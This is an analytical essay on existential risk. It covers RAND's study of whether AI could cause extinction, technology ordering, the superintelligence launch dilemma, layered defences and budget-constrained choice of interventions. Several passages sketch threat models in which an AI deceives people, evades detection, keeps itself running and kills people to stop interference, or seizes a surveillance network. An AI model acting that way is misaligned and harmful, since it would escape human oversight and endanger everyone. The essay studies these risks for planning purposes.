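AI would also be connected to other rows if it used weapons of its own accord. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined what it would take for nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering to kill everyone, and how AI could bring that about. The study analysed scenarios and involved no players or experiments on AI systems, although The Sociable called it a wargame in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

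Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Nuclear war came closest to supporting this hypothesis, because people are so numerous and widely scattered that some would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and to cause extinction, the AI would have to reach those who had isolated themselves. Geoengineering was harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. Some industrial gases warm the planet thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet too hot to live on.

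The researchers concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult for an AI, but they could not rule it out. The AI would need to have the goal of killing everyone and to control important physical systems. It would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and keep itself running after its human maintainers had died. People can watch for each of these conditions and may be able to intervene.

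The study examines only three scenarios, so it can't rule out others, and it does not estimate a probability. It also considers each threat separately, which leaves out the danger of combining them, and an AI capable of one such attack might well be capable of two. If a pathogen left 800,000 people alive and a nuclear winter then killed 99% of them, only 8,000 would remain. That is the bottom of the range in which Rodriguez guessed that extinction becomes more likely than survival.

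Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone quickly. Once people had permanently lost control, it could order some of them to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and it would have billions of years to carry out the plan. This is a good objection to any argument that depends on survivors hiding until the attack is over. But it assumes that people permanently lose control and that the AI has a lasting goal of killing everyone, which are among the most disputed points. If people could still resist the AI, RAND's reasoning would apply better than the Observatory's.

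### Which technology should come first

A safe superintelligence might instead reduce the other risks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used this possibility to argue that superintelligence should arrive before other dangerous technologies, such as molecular manufacturing and advanced biotechnology. If molecular manufacturing came first, for example, humanity would have to survive it and then survive superintelligence as well. A safe superintelligence that came first could protect people from molecular manufacturing, so they would face only one of the two dangers without its help. The argument needs five premises, and each is open to challenge.

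1. *All these technologies will arrive eventually.* If they will, people can choose only the order. But molecular manufacturing may be impossible, and governments might prevent the creation of mirror life for a very long time. There is little point in hurrying to build a guard against something that never comes.
2. *A safe superintelligence could guard against the others.* It might invent defences and find hidden weapons. However, attack may remain easier than defence even for a superintelligence. Preventing every misuse might also take surveillance so thorough that it amounted to a permanent tyranny.
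3. *The others could not guard against superintelligence.* Nanofactories would probably make matters worse by producing cheap computers. Biotechnology is less clear, because it might one day make people more intelligent and so improve research on AI safety. A frightening accident that people survived could also make governments more careful.
4. *Superintelligence would be about as safe if it came early.* Researchers would have less time to learn how to give it safe goals, and a race to build it would make developers less cautious. Here the argument is at its weakest.
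5. *People can change the order.* Competition makes that hard, and the technologies depend on each other. AI that is good enough to transform biology will probably appear before superintelligence does, so the biological danger could grow before the guard exists.

Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and molecular manufacturing has a 5% chance. If molecular manufacturing comes first, the combined risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first and then protects perfectly against molecular manufacturing, the risk is 10%. Rushing to build superintelligence first therefore lowers the total risk only if the risk from superintelligence itself stays below 14.5%. If superintelligence could remove only half the risk from molecular manufacturing, that limit falls to about 12.3%.

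Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics leave even less room for rushing AI. On those figures, rushing it to gain perfect protection against engineered disease would stop being worthwhile once the risk from AI rose from 10% to 13%. People who believe AI is the largest risk therefore have little reason to rush it as a defence against smaller ones. They could also get the preferred order, with AI first, by slowing the other technologies, a policy known as differential technology development.

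### The launch dilemma

Anyone who built a superintelligence, or a seed AI that could become one, would have to decide whether to turn it on. Baum and Barrett point out that this decision, which Baum had analysed in 2014, depends on the danger of not launching the AI as well as the danger of the AI itself. A safe superintelligence might prevent several other catastrophes, so those risks would remain if it stayed off. Containing the AI would not entirely avoid the dilemma, because whoever controlled it could use it to prevent catastrophes or to cause one.

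Baum and Barrett warn that decisions of this kind are highly sensitive to the numbers, and the estimates already in the catalogue support this. In the Oxford survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19% from all causes and 5% from AI. If the risks are independent, that leaves about 14.7% from everything else, nearly three times the risk from AI. On the same assumption, Ord's estimates of 1 in 6 in total and 1 in 10 from AI leave about 7.4% from everything else, which is less than the risk from AI. A superintelligence that removed all the other risks would therefore seem worth launching under the survey's estimates but too dangerous under Ord's.

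Both figures for AI include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence this century, so they understate the risk of launching one. The comparison also assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove every other risk, which is generous.

The choice is easier if the developers can wait. The 14.7% comes to about 0.17% a year if it is spread evenly over the survey's 92 years. Even on the figures that favour launching, another year of safety work would be worth the delay if it lowered the risk of the launch by more than about 0.17 percentage points. Waiting is less attractive when a less careful rival is close to launching its own system, or when some other catastrophe is unusually near. A developer would also have a commercial reason to believe that one of these was true.

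## Which interventions reduce several risks at once

A measure reduces several risks only if it interrupts each one between its first cause and the last death. Matching measures to risks therefore starts with the points where people can intervene, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues group into three layers of defence.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing to a global scale once it has started. Resilience keeps some people alive after a global catastrophe and able to recover. Anything that causes extinction has to get past all three layers. If c is the chance that a risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience, the probability of extinction is

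p = c × g × e

In the catalogue, c × g is the probability of a global catastrophe and e is the probability of extinction. The table starts from invented figures and halves the figure for one layer at a time.

| Change | c | g | e | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Better prevention | 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Better response | 20% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
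| Better resilience | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 2% | 0.05% |

Halving the chance that any one layer fails halves the risk of extinction. But better resilience leaves the chance of a global catastrophe at 2%, so it is worth less than improving the other layers to somebody who also wants to avoid billions of deaths.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they could halve the most times. A probability close to 100% is usually a poor target. For example, a large asteroid impact would have global effects almost at once, so g is nearly 1 and money does more good if spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food. When all three layers have a reasonable chance of working and the budget is large, it is best to spend on all three, because the cheap improvements in any layer soon run out.

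The equality also requires the other two layers to stay the same. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might halve g but slow research on a treatment, which is one of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' examples of a conflict between layers. If the slower research raised e from 5% to 8%, the risk of extinction in the table would fall only to 0.08%.

How a risk gets past each layer suggests what might stop it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the origin of an engineered pandemic released by terrorists as malicious. The pandemic grows by cascading from person to person, and it reaches everyone because people carry it. Their AI example is an agent that unexpectedly improves itself and kills people to stop them interfering. Its developers did not foresee the danger, which grows through one or a few large jumps and reaches everyone because the agent is trying to reach them.

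The same measure can be strong against one technology and useless against another, even within one layer of defence. Early detection is valuable against a pandemic, since catching one case early prevents many later ones, but it is worth less against an AI that gains its capabilities in a single jump. A closed shelter can keep out a disease that travels with people, but an agent trying to kill everyone can anticipate the shelter and look for it. Self-copying machines would spread like a disease, and they might also reach places where nobody had carried them.

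### A grid for finding overlaps

Avin and colleagues look for overlaps by placing six example strategies in their grid of critical systems and mechanisms of spread:

- asteroid deflection
- digital resilience
- food production without photosynthesis
- limits on human contact during a pandemic
- nuclear disarmament
- restrictions on the spread of risky technologies

A strategy appears in every cell where it would help protect that system from a failure that spreads in that way. The colour of a cell shows how many strategies cover it, from grey for none to dark green for three or more. The grid of dangers has the same layout, so a reader can compare the two cell by cell to find gaps, where there are several dangers and no strategy, and to find strategies that might reduce several risks because they appear in many dangerous cells.

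The count can make a cell look well covered even when one of its dangers has only a single defence. Three of the six strategies protect harvests from a darkened sky, for example, but only food production without photosynthesis would help after a volcanic eruption.

A strategy can also look broad because it has a broad name. "Restrictions on the spread of risky technologies" covers both DNA order screening and controls on the most capable AI models, but these are separate policies with different staff and different ways to fail, so funding one does not help the other.

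Five measures look broad enough to reduce risks from synthetic biology, molecular manufacturing and AI: agreeing on a common treaty, developing protective technologies first, making food and supplies resilient, building refuges, and improving relations between great powers.

### One treaty for three technologies

Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), proposes a binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He argues that it must be global because research can move to countries that allow it. Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human, threatened to do so in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. A state that regulated alone might also put its industries at a disadvantage, and competing states might race ahead without safeguards.

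Wilson prefers one treaty to three because he expects the technologies to merge, for instance in an AI that designs new organisms. A single flexible treaty could also cover dangers nobody has identified yet. Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, also include geoengineering.

The central mechanism would work roughly as follows:

1. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public decides whether there are "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology.
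2. If there are, every member state has to apply the measures that the body prescribes, which could range from safety rules to a ban.
3. Anyone who wants to continue the work has to rebut the concern.
4. Member states can overturn the body's decision by a vote.

Under Wilson's proposals, laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would have to register, announce certain activities in advance and open their records to international inspectors. Manufacturers would program DNA synthesis machines to refuse dangerous sequences and fit them with electronic locators, an idea Wilson takes from the biologist George Church. Scientists would have to remove the most dangerous details from publications. Wilson suggests that states guard against the worst case even when nobody can estimate its probability, if the cost is modest. His example is an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls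 weapons.

These preventive measures suit biology best, because inspectors can visit laboratories and suppliers and already know many of the rules they would want to enforce. For AI, nobody knows how to build a failsafe that would restrain a superintelligence, so the treaty could delay or forbid such a system but couldn't make it safe. The treaty would also be weaker against molecular manufacturing, because small factories that use common materials would be easy to hide. A determined government could run a secret programme in any of the three fields.

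The record of similar agreements is mixed. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) reprint their survey of international rules, completed in 2019. They found that the rules were fragmented, usually lacked clear means of enforcement, and were not coordinated by any central body. Talks on autonomous weapons had made little progress because the great powers were not interested. The treaties protecting the ozone layer were the great success, largely because the Montreal Protocol has strong enforcement and restricts trade in the banned substances with countries outside it.

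A technology treaty could copy those trade restrictions, but its members would have to give up much more. A state that expects AI to give it military superiority has a far stronger reason to cheat than a maker of refrigerants had. Wilson concedes that states are unlikely to accept widespread rules on entirely speculative risks.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life and the precautionary principle already oblige states to regulate the existential risk from AI. If courts agreed, negotiators would have a legal foundation to build on. They would still need inspectors and penalties because, as the paper acknowledges, no framework for regulating this risk exists.

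### Protective technologies first

Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. Sandbrink and colleagues credit the concept to Bostrom, but the idea is much older. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

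A protective technology can defend against a dangerous one or replace it with something safer. *Differential technology development* gives the example of low-emission energy, which governments have favoured over more polluting kinds. In a later version of the paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues call the approach particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows why order and speed matter by modelling a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Slow growth gives people time to learn about the harm and to develop safeguards, such as vaccines or AI safety research. In the model, harms can become harder to fix as the technology spreads. Suppose people have a 10% chance each year of finding a safeguard while use is limited, but only 2% once it is widespread. Their chance of finding one within five years is 41% if use stays limited and less than 10%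 if it is already widespread.

Depending on the technology, protection can work at any layer, such as prevention (safety research for AI) or response (clean indoor air for a pandemic). According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying superintelligence alone could leave people to face advanced nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help, whereas delaying all the risky technologies together would avoid this, though the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

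*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology while governments regulate AI lightly. Some weapons may be much easier to build than to defend against, and the defences would have to work in every important field. If each of five fields had an independent 90% chance of getting an adequate defence in time, the chance that all five did would be 59%. Defences that covered only some fields could still reduce the total risk a good deal, so the argument applies only to relying on defences alone.

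Researchers sometimes cannot develop a defence first, because they may need to have the dangerous technology before they can work out how to defend against it. This is why nobody can do much about molecular manufacturing yet beyond sketching safer designs. For AI, a policy of putting defensive technology first can backfire. A company may call its models defensive because they help to design vaccines, and use that as a reason to build more capable models sooner. Filters and respirators don't have this problem, since a better filter is of almost no use to an attacker.

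### Food, supplies and refuges

Baum and Barrett describe two ways to make society more resilient. The first is to keep civilisation working through a disaster by building spare capacity and protecting the points that whole networks depend on, such as ports and electrical transformers. The second is to prepare for civilisation's failure by helping communities feed themselves from stockpiles and local production. Some measures of the first kind reduce only a few risks. For example, protecting a power grid against solar storms also protects it against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear weapon, but would not help much in a pandemic.

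Stockpiled food would be useful to survivors of almost any disaster. It would help people stay apart during an engineered pandemic and keep them alive after a war fought with nanotechnology or AI. It would do little good if self-copying machines consumed it. If a mirror bacterium damaged crops for decades, stockpiles might run out, but people might still be able to grow food indoors if they could keep the bacterium out.

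Refuges are places where a small group could survive while everyone outside was dying. They protect against disease by keeping residents away from carriers. People who fled to a refuge after the first reports might bring the disease with them, especially if symptoms took a long time to appear. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention Jebari's proposal for isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied, which would avoid that problem except when new residents replaced the old ones.

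Beckstead doubts that new refuges would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. A new refuge would prevent extinction only if all of these groups died and its own residents survived. Whatever killed the others would probably have a good chance of killing the residents too. The best new refuge would therefore be able to survive what the others couldn't, for example by storing several years of food, which a submarine can't carry.

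Location involves similar compromises. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different parts of the world would withstand seven kinds of disaster, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. It finds no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but even Australia would need trade and international cooperation. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation are among the most common strengths, but many of these conflict. For instance, an isolated country is harder for a disease to reach but also harder to supply.

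Resilience offers little hope against a hostile superintelligence, which could keep looking for survivors. It would still help with AI disasters that end, such as an automated war or the accidental collapse of a power network.

### Better relations between great powers

Good relations between countries help mainly with prevention, because they reduce the rivalry that increases all three risks. Cooperation also strengthens response, because countries that share information can contain an outbreak sooner. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that even a regional war can weaken many defences at once by making global cooperation harder.

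Peace between states would do much less to reduce the risk from a laboratory accident or a group that wants to kill everyone. It would also leave the technical problem of AI unsolved. Two friendly governments could build a superintelligence together and still give it the wrong goals, although they would have more time to get the goals right if they weren't racing.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that coordination can increase risk if it makes countries more dependent on each other and nobody manages the dependence well. More trade and travel can spread a disease or a supply failure further, and joint research could lead to dangerous technologies sooner. These drawbacks are probably small compared with the danger of war between great powers, and governments can limit some of them by keeping spare supplies at home. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to produce good relations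 reliably. Diplomats can arrange a hotline or a treaty, but whether they lower the chance of war depends on what the governments do next.

### The effects side by side

The marks below are rough judgements based on the arguments above, not measured effects.

| Measure and main layer | Synthetic biology | Molecular manufacturing | Artificial intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common treaty (prevention) | Lowers: inspectors can check laboratories and suppliers | Unknown: factories may be easy to hide | Unknown: it could slow a race, but no proven safeguard exists for it to require |
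| Protective technologies first (prevention and response) | Lowers: filters and respirators work against many pathogens | Unknown: nobody can test a defence yet | Lowers through safety research; raises if people speed up AI to build defences |
| Food and supplies (resilience) | Lowers in a pandemic: people can stay apart; unknown for mirror life | Lowers after a war; no effect on machines that consume the food | Lowers after a war or accident; no effect on a hostile takeover |
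| Refuges (resilience) | Lowers slightly: isolated people already exist; unknown for mirror life | Unknown: self-copying machines might get in | Lowers slightly after a war; little or no effect on a takeover, because the AI could search for survivors |
| Better relations (prevention) | Lowers for state weapons; little effect on accidents and small groups | Lowers: less reason for an arms race | Lowers: less pressure to rush; no direct effect on the AI's goals |

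Every measure that might help against a hostile takeover acts before the takeover happens. In the formula, g and e are both close to 100% for that pathway, so working on anything except c would achieve little. With ordinary engineered diseases, by contrast, all three layers can reduce the risk.

Few cells in the table contain "lowers" without a qualification. Many of the qualifications come from splitting technologies into their pathways. A table with one mark per technology would hide these qualifications and make the measures seem to apply more broadly than they do.

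### Does breadth earn priority?

Avin and colleagues warn that reducing several risks doesn't by itself make a measure a priority. This is a better guide than Rhodes and Kemp's view that better general preparedness is "an obvious priority" because it helps with several catastrophic risks. The case for breadth has three premises, and any of them can be false for a given measure.

A measure should be credited only with reducing the risks it actually lowers. Suppose that a programme of food and supplies lowers the risks from engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids by a tenth each. On Ord's estimates, these six risks add up to about 3.55%, so the programme lowers the total by about 0.36 percentage points. A planner who wrongly assumed that it also lowered the 10% risk from AI by a tenth would count 1.36 points, almost four times the actual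 reduction.

An intervention also has to raise any risks by less than it lowers the others. If the same food storage programme increased the risk from AI from 10% to 10.4%, the harm would outweigh its reductions in all six other risks combined. Food stores are unlikely to do that, but protective technologies that depend on building more capable AI are more likely to.

The third premise concerns cost and time. A broad measure that costs three times as much as a narrow one has to do three times as much good to be equally cost-effective. One inspectorate may be cheaper than three, and food stockpiles are also useful in ordinary famines, so part of their funding might come from other budgets. But a treaty that needs every country's agreement could take decades to negotiate, while a rule for one technology in a few countries might take a year.

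Even a measure that satisfies all three premises can reduce total risk less than a narrow measure that targets a large enough risk. On Ord's figures, research that lowered the risk from AI by only 4% would reduce total risk more than the programme that lowered six other risks by 10% each. If the risk from AI were 1% instead of 10%, the research would have to lower it by more than a third to match the programme. People who disagree about the size of the risk from AI can therefore disagree about whether to prefer broad measures, even if they agree on what every measure does.

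Measures that reduce several risks have an advantage when nobody trusts the risk estimates. Baum and Barrett point out that if an action lowers two risks, it matters less which of them is larger. Suppose one expert puts the risk from synthetic biology at 0.2% and the risk from nanotechnology at 0.1%, and another reverses these figures. A measure that lowers both risks by a tenth removes 0.03 percentage points by either expert's estimates. A measure that lowers only the synthetic biology risk by a fifth removes 0.04 points by the first expert's estimates and 0.02 by the second's. Baum and Barrett add that the size of the risks still matters for comparing different actions, as the case of AI shows.

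*Extinction of the human species* makes a less direct argument for broad interventions. It suggests that a civilisation that avoids lesser catastrophes, or deals with them well, will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when it faces a threat that could cause extinction. This is plausible and would favour good government and international cooperation over stockpiles. But it is hard to test, and an institution that handles floods well may not know how to respond to a superintelligence.

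A measure that reduces several risks is therefore worth examining early, but breadth alone doesn't justify funding it. Of the five, food and supplies have the strongest case for disasters that leave survivors, because they need no agreement between rivals and are unlikely to make anything worse. Better relations between great powers would address the widest range of causes, if anyone can find a dependable way to improve them. Neither measure is a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

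### Surveillance and lasting tyranny

Surveillance might reduce several risks at once, since it could reveal a home-made virus, a hidden nanofactory or the theft of a dangerous AI model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that surveillance may prevent harm in a world where many people have access to advanced AI, and asks how to design such a system with minimal risk of abuse.

The difficulty arises because so few attackers are needed. If one person in ten million could end humanity, police could not wait for suspicious behaviour, because some attackers would show none. They would have to watch nearly everyone, including people with no known connection to any laboratory. A system that could find one secret project among eight billion people could also find a strike committee, a journalist's source or officers planning to remove a dictator.

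Dictatorships have often ended because people organised against them in secret or because another country defeated them. Worldwide surveillance could prevent both. The people who set it up might be well-meaning, but their successors would inherit it. A tyranny that nobody could remove would fit Bostrom's category of "flawed realization", which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites, and would belong in the column for catastrophes that people survive.

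The invented figures below compare three levels of surveillance.

| Surveillance | Attacks it stops | Extinction from attacks | Lasting tyranny | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1.00% | 0.50% | 1.50% |
| Dangerous materials and equipment | 70% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.90% |
| Everyone | 95% | 0.05% | 2.00% | 2.05% |

Monitoring dangerous materials lowers the total risk, but monitoring everyone raises it above the level with no surveillance. Extending the limited system could at most remove the remaining 0.30% risk of extinction, so it would be a mistake if it added more than 0.30 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If the catalogue counted only extinction, surveillance of everyone would rank first.

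The safest choice depends on how dangerous attackers are. If attacks carried a 10% risk of extinction instead of 1%, the three totals would be about 10.5%, 3.6% and 2.5%, and mass surveillance would be safest. Someone who expects deadly weapons to become very easy to make could therefore support mass surveillance while fearing tyranny as much as opponents of surveillance do. The dispute is partly about technology and partly about whether governments can limit their own power, and no one has good estimates for either.

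Surveillance might also raise the risk from AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that disasters can often grow suddenly through systems designed to concentrate power or control. If a hostile AI, or a small group using AI to seize power, captured a worldwide surveillance network, it would know where everyone was.

Narrow systems avoid much of this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes monitoring DNA synthesis as a measure that could reduce some biological risks at small cost. Records of DNA orders are also of little use for finding political opponents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues refer to work on software that searches encrypted data for threats, which could let investigators find a danger without reading everyone's messages. That protects people only as long as whoever decides what the software searches for is honest. A safer arrangement would split control between institutions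 that can each shut the system down, and would make its legal powers expire unless legislators renewed them. These limits would have to be in place before the system is built, because people living under a tyranny would have little chance to add them.

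## Choosing interventions within a budget

Money spent on one measure can't pay for another, so a planner has to compare what different measures achieve for their cost. Baum and Barrett do this with a formula. P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe if nobody takes the action, Pₐ is the probability if somebody does, C is what the action costs, and X is the severity of the catastrophe:

cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − Pₐ) / C × X

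The loss from an existential catastrophe, X, could be astronomically large, because a catastrophe might prevent an enormous number of future lives. But X is the same for every action being compared, so it cancels out. A planner can therefore choose between screening DNA orders and stockpiling food without estimating X.

Baum and Barrett caution that the formula treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, and that it is debatable whether X still cancels if it is infinite. A catalogue can avoid the first problem by using the probability of extinction instead, but it then leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives. X also cancels only when every option reduces the same kind of risk, so a government choosing between food reserves and a new hospital still has to decide how much preventing a catastrophe is worth.

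### The knapsack problem

The task is to find the set of interventions that lowers total risk the most within the budget. Baum and Barrett compare this to packing a knapsack, where the items are interventions, the space each one takes up is its cost, and the size of the bag is the budget. Ranking interventions by cost-effectiveness doesn't settle which to buy, because many of them are all-or-nothing. An expensive one may be valuable but leave too little money for several cheaper ones that are worth more together.

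A planner with four options can check all 16 possible sets, but thirty options give more than a billion. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, suggests a shortcut in which the planner buys the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the money runs out. This method, known as a greedy algorithm, is quick but doesn't always find the best set.

### A worked example

Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 3% from AI, 0.5% from a pandemic and 0.2% from nanotechnology, and a planner has a budget of 10 units. These figures and the four options below are invented. Each percentage listed for an option is the share of the corresponding risk that it removes.

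| Option | Cost | AI | Pandemic | Nanotechnology | Total reduction (points) | Reduction per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | 6 | 10% | | | 0.300 | 0.0500 |
| Synthesis screening | 3 | | 20% | | 0.100 | 0.0333 |
| Common oversight | 5 | 4% | 8% | 10% | 0.180 | 0.0360 |
| Resilience | 4 | | 25% | 10% | 0.145 | 0.0363 |

Oversight would reduce the AI risk by 4% (0.12 percentage points), the pandemic risk by 8% (0.04) and the nanotechnology risk by 10% (0.02), for a total reduction of 0.18 percentage points.

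The three cheapest options cost 12 together, so the planner can afford two at most. Pairing AI safety with oversight costs 11, which is also over budget, so five pairs remain. The last column shows what each pair would achieve if the risk from AI were only 0.3%.

| Pair | Cost | Reduction, AI risk 3% | Reduction, AI risk 0.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety and resilience | 10 | **0.445** | 0.175 |
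| AI safety and screening | 9 | 0.400 | 0.130 |
| Oversight and resilience | 9 | 0.313 | 0.205 |
| Oversight and screening | 8 | 0.272 | 0.164 |
| Screening and resilience | 7 | 0.220 | **0.220** |

Two measures that act on the same risk achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects. Screening leaves 80% of the pandemic risk, and resilience leaves 75% of that, so 60% remains. The pair therefore removes 40% of the pandemic risk, or 0.20 points, plus 0.02 points of nanotechnology risk, for a total of 0.22. Adding the two options' totals from the first table would give 0.245. The 0.22 figure assumes that resilience works equally well against the pandemics screening fails to stop. If those tend to come from skilled attackers who have also planned for stockpiles and masks, the total reduction is less than 0.22.

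Oversight is the only option that lowers all three risks, but it isn't in the best pair at either rating. The best choice depends on an option's price as well as how many risks it lowers. If oversight cost 4 instead of 5, the planner could combine it with AI safety, and that pair would be the best choice with the AI risk at 3%, with a reduction of 0.468 points.

At the original prices, the best pair of interventions includes resilience whatever the risk from AI. The other intervention depends on how high that risk is rated. Screening is the best choice if the risk is below about 0.68%, AI safety is best if it is above 0.8%, and oversight is best in between.

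The greedy shortcut gives the right answer here, picking AI safety and then resilience. With a budget of 5, it would fail. AI safety would be too expensive, so the planner would buy resilience, which reduces risk very slightly more per unit of cost than oversight, and would have one unit left over. The risk would fall by 0.145 points, while oversight alone would have lowered it by 0.18. Real programmes also come in different sizes, so a planner could list a small and a large version of each as separate items and choose at most one version of each programme.

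### When to pay for better ratings

If a rating can reverse the choice, it may be worth paying researchers to improve it before acting. Barrett points out that research is generally most valuable when it has a good chance of changing the decision. In the example, a study that narrowed the AI risk from "between 1% and 10%" to exactly 3% would not help the planner choose, because AI safety and resilience are the best pair across that whole range. A much cruder study could be more useful if it showed whether the risk was above or below 0.8%.

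Suppose the planner thinks that 3% and 0.3% are equally likely. AI safety and resilience would then lower the risk by 0.31 points on average, more than any other pair. A perfect study would let the planner choose the best pair in either case, lowering the risk by an average of (0.445 + 0.220) / 2, or about 0.333 points. The study would therefore lower the risk by about 0.02 points more, if somebody else pays for it.

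The study is worth nothing if it is paid for from the same budget. If it cost 1, the remaining 9 would be too little to buy both AI safety and resilience. The planner would buy AI safety and screening if the risk turned out to be high, and screening and resilience if it turned out to be low. The average reduction would be (0.400 + 0.220) / 2, or 0.31 points, the same as the planner could have had without the study.

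Barrett measures the value of research in money, again without pricing lives. Before the research, the best action costs c and lowers the risk by d. Afterwards, the planner chooses an action that costs c′ and lowers it by d′. The most the planner should pay for the research, w, is the amount that makes the two equally cost-effective:

d / c = d′ / (c′ + w), so w = c × d′ / d − c′

If two measures each cost 10, and research leads a planner to switch from one that removes 0.20 points to one that removes 0.25, the research is worth up to 10 × 0.25 / 0.20 − 10 = 2.5. Because the findings aren't known in advance, Barrett averages this value, w, over many simulated outcomes. He assumes that budgets are not a constraint, so his method can assign a positive value to a study that a planner with a fixed budget should refuse.

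He illustrates the method with two measures: a thirty-year programme to track and deflect asteroids, at $7.5 billion, and a year's food for everyone on Earth, at $1.8 trillion, based on the roughly 70 cents a day that the world's poorest people spend on food. He assumes that each would remove between 10% and 90% of every risk it acts on. If asteroid and comet impacts were the only danger, the asteroid programme would be about twenty times as cost-effective as the food. When he adds nuclear war, the food becomes two and a half times as cost-effective as the asteroid programme. Perfect information about the risks and the measures would be worth about $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

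These amounts are upper limits, since real research never removes all uncertainty. The model, which Barrett calls notional, also leaves out pandemics, in which food reserves would help too. But it shows how much the choice of intervention can depend on which risks are included. For example, an agency considering only asteroid risk would be right to reject the stockpile.

Barrett advises starting broad and shallow when building a larger model. Researchers would give every risk and every measure a rough range, then add detail where better information would be most valuable. For a catalogue, this means making a rough entry in every row before refining any of them.

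### What benefit-cost studies have found

A benefit-cost study puts a monetary value on preventing a catastrophe, so that a finance ministry can compare it with building a railway. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (*Risks*, December 2025) reviews earlier studies and presents its own model. Matheny found in 2007 that halving the risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century would be worth far more than it cost. For ordinary disasters, Mechler's 2016 review found that the benefits of prevention were typically about four times the costs. Jones concluded in 2025 that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risks from AI would be reasonable, even if future generations were given no weight.

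Most such studies consider only one risk, so they can support spending to reduce that risk without showing that it should come first. Valuing projects separately can also mislead. Martin and Pindyck (2015), as summarised by the American Economic Association, argue that the value of deflecting asteroids depends on what else society does. If another project removes the threat of catastrophic climate change, people face less danger overall and become somewhat less willing to pay for asteroid defence, even though the risk from asteroids is unchanged.

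The *Risks* article models all catastrophic risks that people wholly or partly cause, and estimates that halving them from 2026 to 2125 would add 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival. The gain hardly depends on how large the risk is, because halving a higher risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the higher risk also shortens the future that follows. If the yearly risk is a small number r, halving it for a century prevents extinction with a probability of about 50r. If the risk then returns to its old level, humanity can expect to last about another 1/r years. The expected gain is the product of the two, or about 50 years for any small r.

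The money totals are less reliable. The article gives the benefit as $1,315 to $1,831 trillion in one place and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion in another. Multiplying its life years by its figure of $13,138 for yearly output per person gives about $3,900 to $5,400 trillion, which matches neither. Its "considerably plausible" range of risk comes from striking statements by individual writers and is equivalent to roughly 7% to 77% over a hundred years. One is Martin Rees's view that our present civilisation has no better than even odds of surviving this century, which the article treats as a 50% chance of human extinction. The model also fails under ordinary assumptions about the future, because any discount rate above 0.0001% a year produces negative benefits for some levels of risk.

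Even with consistent totals, the article would lack the information needed for the catalogue's intervention columns. It assumes that people halve the risk but doesn't explain how they would do it or what it would cost. Together, the studies make a good case that governments spend too little on catastrophic risks, but they are little help in dividing a budget among those risks.

### Asking experts what measures achieve

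Very few people have tried to estimate how much each measure would reduce existential risk. One attempt grew out of *Visualizing the Existential Risk Landscape* (Lorch, 2020), a student-style web project meant to help people grasp the size of the danger. The first version had no estimates for interventions, and Lorch hoped to interview experts and add a section on them. The later estimates came from a survey of experts at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and other organisations. According to the project's explanation of the survey, which doesn't give the number of participants, each expert had less than ten minutes to produce the figures.

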